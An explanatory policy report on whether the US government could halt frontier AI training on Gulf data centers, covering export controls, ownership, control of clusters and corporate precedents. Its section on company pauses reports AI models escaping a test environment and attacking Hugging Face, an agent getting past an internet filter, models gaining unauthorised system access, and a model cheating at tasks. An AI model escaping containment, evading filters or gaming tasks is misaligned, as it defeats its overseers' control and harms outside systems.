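# Whether US leverage over AI companies, staff, chips and model weights makes the location of compute secondary

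## The claim, the counterclaim and what a training cluster needs to run

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised AI chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. US companies design and sell almost all of the chips, and since 2025 they have joined the governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar in planning very large data centers in the Gulf. American officials and researchers disagree about how this affects US control of the technology. Some argue that a data center's location is secondary because the US government has authority over the companies that use it, their American staff, the supply of chips and the trained models. Others argue that the host country has more leverage in a crisis because it controls the site and the people on it.

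Suppose an American company is training a new AI model in a data center near Abu Dhabi, and the US president learns something alarming about the model and wants the training run stopped that night. The disagreement is about who could stop it.

A training run is a computation, often lasting weeks or months, in which thousands of chips adjust the numbers that make up a model, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model. A cluster is a set of chips networked together for one job. Frontier training, which means training or further developing the most capable current models, takes the largest clusters.

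One cluster may involve three companies, possibly from three countries. The owner has the building and the chips. The operator runs the machines, often from abroad, through management software and accounts that engineers call the control plane. The tenant rents the machines and decides what they compute. The host state is the country where the building stands.

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Exporters of advanced AI chips need a BIS licence for many destinations. A licence allows them to send particular goods to a particular buyer, and BIS can attach conditions to it. The EAR also restrict some activities of "US persons", which means US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United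 States.

### What the Gulf projects consist of

The current building programme began with President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, a week after his administration scrapped a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports to most countries. In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president unveiled a campus for 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati state-backed AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies, and only US hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies) and approved cloud providers would have access. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating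 data centers there.

Saudi Arabia made its deals through Humain, a new company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* reported that Nvidia promised Humain 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt (MW) data center and that AMD announced a $10 billion partnership. Amazon and Humain also committed more than $5 billion to an "AI zone" in the kingdom. After the tour, Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the administration had not yet disclosed crucial terms and might not have settled them.

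Far less capacity is running than these figures suggest. Press reports often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus, which is the whole 5 GW plan, with its first phase, Stargate UAE. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and its first 200 MW were due in 2026. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive of Khazna, G42's data center business, said that builders had enclosed two 100 MW halls and that customers would receive capacity before the end of the year, though Khazna has an obvious interest in saying so. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), published in late October by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, called the first phase's progress unclear and described everything beyond it as "on paper". *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian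 attacks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) cites six people familiar with the project who said the plan was being reconsidered after Iran struck data centers in the region. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus.

Chips have also arrived slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia processors each for G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) estimates that this is enough for a data center of about 100 MW in each country. At that ratio, a 1 GW cluster needs about 350,000 processors. Only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026, when a new rule lifted the restrictions on chip sales to the UAE.

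In Saudi Arabia, Humain received at least some chips in December 2025, and some government services reportedly use them. Its latest project with Nvidia is for 84 MW, against a target of more than 6 GW by 2034, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. Qatar has only an approval so far. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would allow the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centers and the rest to QAI, a state-owned company.

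Ownership therefore differs by location, and this directly affects the president's problem. In Qatar, most of the chips would sit in American-owned buildings. In Abu Dhabi, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said that the chips under his company's first licence will serve American customers such as Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes the Americans tenants of an Emirati supplier. The phrase "operated in partnership" in the Commerce Department's announcement does not make clear who has the accounts that can stop a job.

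For now, the president's problem is hypothetical. All the data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 340 MW, and the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster alone would use almost three times as much at full load. The Commerce Department also presented the campus mainly as a place for inference, or running finished models for users, because nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. But the cluster could also be used for training, and the published agreements contain no promise that it won't be.

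### The claim: control follows the companies and the chips

The best-known defender of the Gulf agreements is David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In May 2025 he said he was "genuinely perplexed" by the criticism, and TechSpot reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a partner in the Abu Dhabi project, promptly backed him. Sacks argues first from the bulk of the hardware, saying that an inspector checking for missing chips need only visit the data center and "count the server racks". That July he was confident that the Gulf states "will honour our security agreement", according to The National (2025). *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser* (Combs, 2026) reports that at Davos the following January he compared the newest AI computers to giant mainframes that nobody could carry off in a suitcase. His larger reason for the deals was that the United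 States will have won its race with China if the whole world runs on American chips and models in five years.

Sacks was responding to a fear of smuggling. Counting the racks shows that the chips are still in Abu Dhabi, but not who controls them or whether anyone in Washington could switch them off. The broader claim, that the United States could halt frontier AI work wherever it takes place, requires more premises than Sacks gave, and other writers supply most of them.

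The claim depends partly on who will use the machines. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) forecast that US hyperscalers would operate most of the Gulf's compute, or that closely linked firms such as G42 would operate it or supply it to American companies. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 and held a seat on its board. If the forecast is right, orders to a handful of companies headquartered in the United States would cover most of the capacity.

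Another premise is that a host country could do little with a site it seized. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, acknowledged that a state might pool its chips to build one massive model, but judged that "nationalizing and aggregating existing data centers would not be straightforward". They thought the risk would be even smaller if Washington spread chips among several companies, and they preferred joint ventures or American subsidiaries so that a US company would be "on the hook". This concession to the other side carries some weight because they were arguing for limits on the deals.

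Host countries also depend on a continuing supply of American chips, because AI chips age quickly and each new generation of models needs more of them. China could not replace that supply in 2025, when it was not making enough advanced chips for its own market. A Gulf government that defied Washington would keep the machines it had but risk losing the next shipment. The case that location is secondary is serious because the people who direct the work answer to US law, the site is worth much less without them, and the host will want more chips next year.

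The case is weakest where it relies on terms that governments can change. For example, licence conditions gave Washington a say in how Emirati buyers used their chips until the July 2026 rule lifted the licence requirement. Just Security's contributors concluded that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. They also reported an Emirati promise that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors. If the UAE keeps that promise, Washington's authority over G42 as a company could replace some of the authority it gave up over G42's purchases.

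### The counterclaim: the host has the site

Jimmy Goodrich, a senior technology adviser to the research organisation RAND, took the opposing view. He told Axios in May 2025 that whoever controls most of the world's computing will control the future of AI, and asked, if the servers are "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert, how much control do you have?" He expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the Gulf, so he was doubting the same arrangement that supporters find reassuring. He also expected the Gulf states to keep hedging between Washington and Beijing.

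In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, an essay first published in Foreign Policy, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) compared the deals to the long American dependence on Gulf oil. They warned that unlimited exports would leave the technology "at the whims of autocratic regimes" with growing ties to China. They preferred a deal that would let US companies build some data centers with local partners, keep the largest and most sophisticated operations in the United States, and limit Emirati firms to enough chips for models a generation behind the best. They also believed that Washington had the stronger bargaining position at the time because Beijing had no comparable offer. They disagree with Sacks largely over whether that advantage would last once the chips were in place.

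Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper of a nine-month project, gives the fullest account of the risks. Besides theft of chips and weights, it covers three risks tied to the host country. The host government may have legal powers to make companies on its soil disclose data or alter their operations, and even close allies' laws do not always fit American interests. Data centers are also expensive and slow to replace, which gives the host bargaining power in a dispute. Finally, the sites are physically exposed, and no agreement with the host can remove that risk. The Brookings researchers expect the danger to vary with the operator, the work on the machines and the host's alignment with the United States, and they do not conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. Their paper sets out questions for later study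 but does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

Officials in a host country can sound closer to the critics than to Sacks. In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, described data centers as critical national infrastructure that the country must secure "as sovereign assets". He was talking about protection from attack, but the phrase fits poorly with the idea that the machines in Abu Dhabi are, for practical purposes, American.

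Egan (2025) takes a position between the two camps in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and among its closest allies while supplying other partners, including the Gulf states, with less compute, under safeguards. President Trump has recently treated location as decisive. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that on 20 November 2026 Trump threatened American companies that build data centers abroad with "a tremendous tax", saying that China would otherwise "take all of them". He gave no details and said that he had not yet told his own officials.

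Sacks and his allies were defending the deals against fears of smuggling, and their critics were worried about dependence over many years. Neither side was writing about an emergency stop, so their arguments bear only indirectly on the president's problem, and it is better to begin with the cluster.

### What a run needs, and who can withhold it

A training run stops if any one of several inputs fails. The table lists the main ones for a cluster in Abu Dhabi where an American tenant is training a model. The entries are inferences from who supplies and holds each input, and later evidence may qualify them.

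| The run needs | Can Washington withhold it? | Can the host withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New chips and spare parts, yes. Chips already on site, no, unless they have a remote lock | Yes. Police or soldiers can close the building or seize the machines |
| Power | No | Yes, through the state's utilities, though on-site generators may bridge a gap |
| Cooling | No, apart from replacement parts | Yes, by cutting power or water, or by entering the plant |
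| Network | In part, where American firms run the links | Yes, for cables on its territory |
| Operating staff | US persons only | Yes, through residence permits, police and access to the site |
| Software | Yes, for accounts, licences and updates that American firms control. Copies on site may go on working | In part. It can block access from abroad but may be unable to supply a substitute |
| Weights | Yes, before the company sends them abroad. Afterwards only if the company can delete or lock every copy | It can seize the machines that store them, though encryption may make them useless |
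| A company directing the run | Yes, if the company is American | In part, by barring the company from the site or pressing its local staff |

Electricity is the clearest example of the host's control over what a cluster needs to run. State-backed bodies in the UAE plan power generation, transmission and much of the demand together, according to The National, and the country does not yet let companies sign their own power purchase agreements. A foreign tenant therefore has little chance of buying electricity without going through the state. The government-backed utilities Taqa and Ewec are building a 1 GW gas plant to supply data centers. Cooling matters almost as much, because without it AI chips overheat, slow down and shut themselves off within minutes. The Brookings paper mentions cooling systems, transformers and generators as single components whose failure can take a large cluster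 offline.

A cluster has two networks. One joins the chips to each other inside the building, and a run cannot continue without it. The other joins the building to the outside world, and a run with its data already on site may continue for some time after that link fails. Cutting the outside cable might therefore have the opposite effect from the one the president wants, because the run would continue and engineers in California could no longer send the command to stop it. Al Kuwaiti's list of what the UAE must protect includes the substations, cable routes and subsea links as well as "every vendor with remote access", the same connections through which an American company would act.

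The US and the UAE each have only partial authority over a cluster's staff. A workforce report cited by Just Security found that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent had studied in the country, so many of the people who run a Gulf cluster are probably neither Emirati nor American. Washington has no general power over an Indian or British technician in Abu Dhabi. The UAE can end that technician's right to live there, but it cannot so easily force skilled people to stay and work.

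On this list, Washington has the most power over goods and services that come from outside the host country, while the host has the most power over whatever is physically present. Most of the American powers are slow, and Washington can act within hours only through the software and the company directing the run.

Withholding an input is also easier than replacing it. Either government may be able to stop a training run, so if a US president wants a run in Abu Dhabi stopped and the government there agrees, a telephone call would be enough. If the host wants the run to continue, it has to replace whatever the Americans withdraw, starting with the software, the expertise and usable weights. A host with only the building and the electricity would have idle chips, and much of the argument between the two camps is about how long they would stay idle.

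### Three meanings of "halt"

Stopping or controlling AI work abroad can mean halting a training run in progress, preventing anyone from using a trained model, or preventing growth in the compute available for such work. Advocates on both sides speak of these as a single result, but a measure that achieves one may do nothing to achieve the others.

Stopping a run in progress is the most immediate form of leverage. A command from the tenant or the operator can do it, as can the loss of power, cooling or the internal network. The effect may be brief, because developers regularly save the weights in files known as checkpoints so that they don't lose weeks of work to a fault. After a power cut, anyone with the latest checkpoint, the training software and enough chips can resume from there. A partly trained model may also be useful as it is, so a run stopped near its end may already have given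 its owner most of what they wanted.

Preventing the use of a trained model requires control over every copy of its weights. Although weights are expensive to produce, Patel and colleagues put them at a few terabytes, which fit on a handful of ordinary drives. Running a model for a modest number of users also takes far fewer chips than training it did. Shutting down the whole Abu Dhabi site would therefore not prevent the model's use if a copy had already left the building. Deleting or locking every copy would prevent it even if the machines stayed on, and the machines could be used for other work the same day.

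Export controls are most effective at preventing future growth. If BIS refuses a licence for the next 100,000 chips, the cluster does not expand and its existing chips eventually fall behind newer ones, but the current training run is unaffected. The same is true to some degree of penalties on a company, which may deter it from its next project abroad long before they affect the present one.

In the president's case, a licence refusal would come far too late. If the host cut the power, the run would stop but the checkpoints would remain intact. The fastest route that does not need the UAE's consent starts with the American tenant, whose engineers can end the job remotely if their accounts still work and nobody in Abu Dhabi can restart it. Whether they would do so on the president's word depends on what he can lawfully order an American company to do with a cluster abroad.

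## Orders to American companies with clusters abroad

The nearest precedent for such an order is a letter the Commerce Department sent on 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The company announced the same day that it was withdrawing both models from everyone, without trying to sort users by nationality, though it believed the order was a misunderstanding. It left its other models running.

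### From Washington to headquarters

BIS can tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter covered exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

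Denying people the use of a trained model, as the letter did, is different from stopping a run in progress. A similar letter could forbid the tenant in Abu Dhabi to send more code or weights there, or to let a foreign technician handle what it had already sent. It is less clear that an export rule could forbid an American company to keep computing with material already on the machines. To do that, the president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once he has declared a national emergency, the act lets him block dealings in which a foreign national has an interest, such as renting machines from G42.

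Neither law mentions training runs, so a company would have grounds to contest the order, but executives who wilfully ignored it would face up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic complied before arguing its case. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after a freeze that The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* puts at roughly three weeks. DW reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government.

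A president's announcement has much less force than such a letter. When Trump threatened in November to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, he named no statute authorizing it. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* points out that only Congress can levy a tax, and that the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the emergency powers act does not authorize tariffs.

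Presidents also get results without using legal powers. A recent example involves Nvidia, on which every Gulf project depends. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair that raised national security questions. The board turned down his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November. Trump claimed credit, saying that the directors "decided to do what we wanted them to do". WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Vice President JD Vance had helped make the case to the directors. Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO* adds that the board acknowledged input from senior officials.

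Trump had an obvious interest in exaggerating his part. The directors also had their own reasons, because only the government could reassure them about the security risk, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% on the day. The episode is good evidence that a president can reach an American company's board over a weekend, but weak evidence that a board would abandon a valuable training run because he asked.

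The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an even weaker means of stopping companies, because it is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, which all have or plan data centers in the Gulf, did not sign.

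### From headquarters to the machines

If the American tenant receives the order and decides to obey, its engineers in California can stop the run without help from anyone in Abu Dhabi. An engineer with the right account can use the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the machines, to cancel the job from anywhere with a connection. The processes on each machine end within minutes and the chips go idle.

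The checkpoints are still in storage at that point, so the engineers have more to do. They can revoke the accounts of local staff and the automatic credentials that machines use to fetch code and data. They can also block access to the company's code and delete the stored weights. If the company encrypted the weights and kept the decryption keys in the United States, the engineers can withhold the keys instead of deleting the weights.

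These commands travel over a network that the host can cut, and they affect only machines that still accept the company's accounts. A technician in the building can restart a machine from a local disk and create a new administrator account. Revoking a password in California does not affect a copy of the code already saved on a drive in Abu Dhabi. A company that expected resistance would do better to delete or lock the checkpoints before cancelling the job, because an idle cluster would alert everyone on site.

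Under friendly conditions, the leading companies have shown that they can stop their own work. OpenAI did so after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet with their tools. It also reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which software rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

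OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then announced a much broader pause. Anthropic's pause came between the two, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to disclose such a pause.

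| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Frontier models with code or internet tools in research clusters; reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, work on customer products | Two weeks for the models meant for release; until 28 August for the largest run; some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
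| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models; outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, internal ones | Service to customers | Several weeks; some high-risk training was still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | The run that had gone wrong, then other training, evaluation and running of the most capable models with tools | Work on less capable models | No end date when OpenAI announced it |

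OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates for the largest run but leaves unclear whether the company stopped a run in progress or delayed one that had not begun. OpenAI wrote in August that its largest "planned" run was on hold and in September that it had "restarted" the run. Delaying a run is much easier than stopping one in progress, and the president would need companies to do the latter.

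Restarting OpenAI's paused work took longer than stopping it, because staff had to review each item to decide what could safely resume. A significant part was still paused in mid-August. The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a new alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, engineers discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to cheat at its tasks, then resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

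Both companies chose to pause and decided for themselves what to leave running. OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay its Astra model, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Both companies rent much of their compute from American cloud companies, which had no reason to object. No landlord, local manager or foreign government wanted the work to continue, so the pauses did not test whether headquarters could stop work over the opposition of one of them.

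### Three ownership patterns

A US order has the most effect when an American company owns the data center and runs the machines. Amazon's cloud business already has sites in the UAE, and most of the chips that Washington has approved for Qatar would go to American-owned data centers. The company that receives the order also controls the accounts and the code and holds the contracts with the staff. Its control is weakest at the local subsidiary, which is normally a company under the host country's law with employees who live there. If the host government sends police to the site, the American parent's engineers will probably have stopped the run by the time it loses physical control of the equipment, which it would still own.

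An order to an American company with clusters abroad has to specify the computing work as well as the site. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy, told EnterpriseAM in an article about war damage in the Gulf that large cloud companies can move a job to another data center fairly easily. An order to stop computing in Abu Dhabi might therefore only move the run to Virginia. But companies' ability to move work has limits. After strikes in March 2026 damaged two of its data center zones in the UAE, Amazon said it could not restore data and services that customers had kept only in one of them.

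In the president's case, an American company rents machines in a building that an Emirati company owns. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, they said that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If the contracts match that announcement, Washington can send one order to OpenAI about the job and another to Oracle about the machines it runs on. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, announced a 500 MW data center in partnership with Humain in November 2025, which may turn out to be a similar arrangement.

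OpenAI can cancel its job and lock its weights without G42's help, provided it acts before G42 disconnects it, but it cannot make G42 switch off the chips. Once the Americans had left, G42 would still have a powered building full of working chips, which it could use itself or rent to someone else. The order would stop the current run and might deny others the use of the model, but it would not reduce the compute available for the next run. Marks also notes that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it, which gives a landlord time to prepare if relations are deteriorating.

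When a host-owned company uses American chips for its own purposes, nobody Washington can command has the authority to cancel a job, because the company has no American headquarters. Humain plans to install around 27,000 Nvidia processors in its latest project, and G42 is due to receive a fifth of the UAE's planned chip imports. The Commerce Department can order Nvidia to withhold support and American software companies to close accounts, which would make such a cluster harder to run over time.

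In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to develop an "assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centers. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a House committee that the company would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, and that American officials could then be sure nobody was using the clusters improperly, according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. The framework is voluntary, and being able to see a training run would not by itself let American officials stop it. Washington has more control over what G42 owns in the United States, where its cloud subsidiary Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW. American officials could threaten action against that site to influence a decision in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would still make the decision.

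### When the local company refuses

In two semiconductor industry disputes, people on site refused to follow orders from headquarters. Neither dispute involved an American parent company or an AI cluster.

In 2018 Arm, the British company whose designs are inside most of the world's smartphones, sold 51% of its Chinese business to investors led by a Chinese private equity firm. In June 2020 the board of the resulting joint venture, Arm China, voted seven to one to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over undisclosed conflicts of interest. Arm and its main Chinese partner, which together held a clear majority of the shares, agreed on the decision. But Wu was still the company's registered legal representative and had its official seal, which Chinese companies use to sign contracts and file documents. He stayed, kept managing the staff and issued statements in the company's name denying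 that the board had removed him.

Arm China's owners had the law and a majority of the shares on their side, but they needed almost two years and the cooperation of the Shenzhen authorities to remove its chief executive. The authorities registered a new legal representative only in April 2022. Arm could have put more pressure on the business by refusing to supply it, but that would have hurt Arm as well. In its 2023 share prospectus, Arm attributed about a quarter of its annual revenue to Arm China and warned investors that Arm did not control the venture's operations.

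The chipmaker Nexperia is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, and the Chinese company Wingtech owned all of its shares. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself a veto over major company decisions. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, and put almost all of the shares under the management of an independent custodian. The Netherlands now had effective control of Nexperia's Dutch parent company. But about 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, mostly to a subsidiary's factory in Dongguan, where the court could not enforce its orders.

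China banned exports from the factory on 4 October. The factory's managers told employees that they could refuse instructions from outside the country. In response, headquarters stopped shipping silicon wafers to Dongguan later that month, and the managers looked for Chinese suppliers. Carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow some exports, but the court's measures stayed in force and the two halves of the company were still in dispute.

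Each side at Nexperia could stop the other's production within weeks, and neither could quickly replace what the other withheld. An American AI company abroad would start from a better position than the Dutch in one respect, because a cluster without usable software and weights produces nothing of value to the host, whereas the Dongguan factory had machines, trained workers and stocks of wafers when the dispute began. The company would also lose that advantage faster, because anyone who copied the weights and training code before the accounts closed would never need the company to supply them again.

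### Would an American G42 obey?

The administration has tried to create an American company that it could send orders to about the clusters G42 owns. BIS's July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows G42 and Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. If they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they must apply to keep the privilege. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

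BIS did not explain what becoming a US company means. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean moving the headquarters to the United States. But BIS used the phrase "U.S.-headquartered" for the eight American companies it approved in the same rule, and used different wording for G42. Incorporating a parent company in Delaware, selling a majority of the shares to Americans, or placing the most sensitive part of the business under a separate American board might be enough. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it.

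The condition also appears only in the explanation that BIS published with the rule. Under the regulation itself, the approval expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, the rule would require BIS to act even if G42 became American by any of these definitions. The vagueness may be deliberate, since an expiring privilege gives Washington something to bargain with. EnterpriseAM also mentions that the administration likes to take stakes in important companies.

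In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was thinking of selling some shares to American investors. Bloomberg reported on 4 September that the talks extended to a majority stake, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. G42 has announced no deal. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to seek renewal of the approval rather than restructure the company to keep it.

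If G42 were American-owned, US courts could require it to hand over data stored anywhere in the world, and US officials could send its directors an order like the one Anthropic received. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep their data under their own control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch. If he is right, G42's customers think the owner's nationality matters.

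A Delaware parent would matter much less to control of the site. The parent would be a US person under the EAR, but an Emirati subsidiary that ran the data center would remain an Emirati company. Washington would instruct the parent, the parent would instruct the subsidiary, and managers in Abu Dhabi would decide whether to obey, as Wu did at Arm China. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. A sale of shares would not by itself remove him or anyone he had appointed.

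An American buyer would gain more practical control from the administrator accounts and encryption keys than from its shares. If it moved both to the United States, its engineers could stop a run on G42's machines as easily as OpenAI could stop one of its own. The Emirati government could still seize the building, which would remain on its land.

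## Export controls on American staff working on foreign compute

Even if G42 remains wholly Emirati, some of its engineers may be American, and US export law applies to individuals as well as companies. In some circumstances, the US government can make it a crime for an American to keep doing a technical job in Abu Dhabi.

### What section 744.6 forbids

Section 744.6 of the EAR bars US persons from supporting certain activities abroad without a BIS licence, even if no American goods are involved.

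Most foreigners without permanent residence are US persons only while they are in the United States, so an Indian engineer on a temporary visa is a US person while working in California but not after she leaves the country. An American company's foreign branch is also a US person, but at a subsidiary incorporated in Abu Dhabi, the controls on US persons apply only to the American staff.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the government's online edition of the rule, defines "support" broadly. In the text in force in August 2026, it includes shipping goods between foreign countries, arranging for others to do so, and "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist a listed end use. Keeping a cluster running is a service, so an American engineer's legal position depends on what the cluster's users are doing with it.

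| End use that needs a licence | Where the restriction applies | Does it cover work in the UAE? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except a list of exempt ones | Yes |
| Missiles | A list of countries of concern for missile technology, and Cuba | Yes |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide | Yes |
| Whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors | Outside the Australia Group, a club of states that coordinate such controls | Yes |
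| Military intelligence | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few embargoed states such as Iran | Not for Emirati agencies |
| Advanced chip production | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | No |

AI is not in the table, and BIS cannot simply add it, because Congress set the permitted subjects in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) lists them as weapons of mass destruction, missiles, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence. Congress added other foreign security and intelligence services in December 2022. BIS proposed using the new power in July 2024, but the August 2026 text of the section does not include the proposal.

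BIS has more freedom in deciding what counts as support for a listed end use. It can tell people, by letter or public notice, that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" such support. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can also authorise an oral notice, if a written one follows within two working days. If officials had the names and numbers of the Americans at a site in Abu Dhabi, they could therefore telephone them on the night of a crisis. Applying for a licence would be little help to the engineers, because BIS's policy is to refuse applications for work that would make a material contribution to weapons.

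An individual who wilfully violates the rule faces the same maximum prison sentence as an executive who ignores an order to the company, and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger.

### Americans working on AI in a partner country

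BIS applied these restrictions to AI on 13 May 2025 in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). Under this guidance, an American may need a licence for work that could help train an AI model for a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies only if the American has knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The location of the machines makes no difference. An American in Abu Dhabi who helped a Chinese company train a model for China's military intelligence would need a licence, but the same engineer could help G42 or OpenAI train a commercial model without one.

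The law firm A&O Shearman points out in *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* that the May 2025 documents are not official rules. A prosecutor would have to rely on section 744.6 itself.

A binding rule followed on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centers, wherever they are, that provide large amounts of compute to companies from the same group of countries. The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including foreign operators that had no part in importing it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An existing data center can also come under the rule if it changes customers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim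 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

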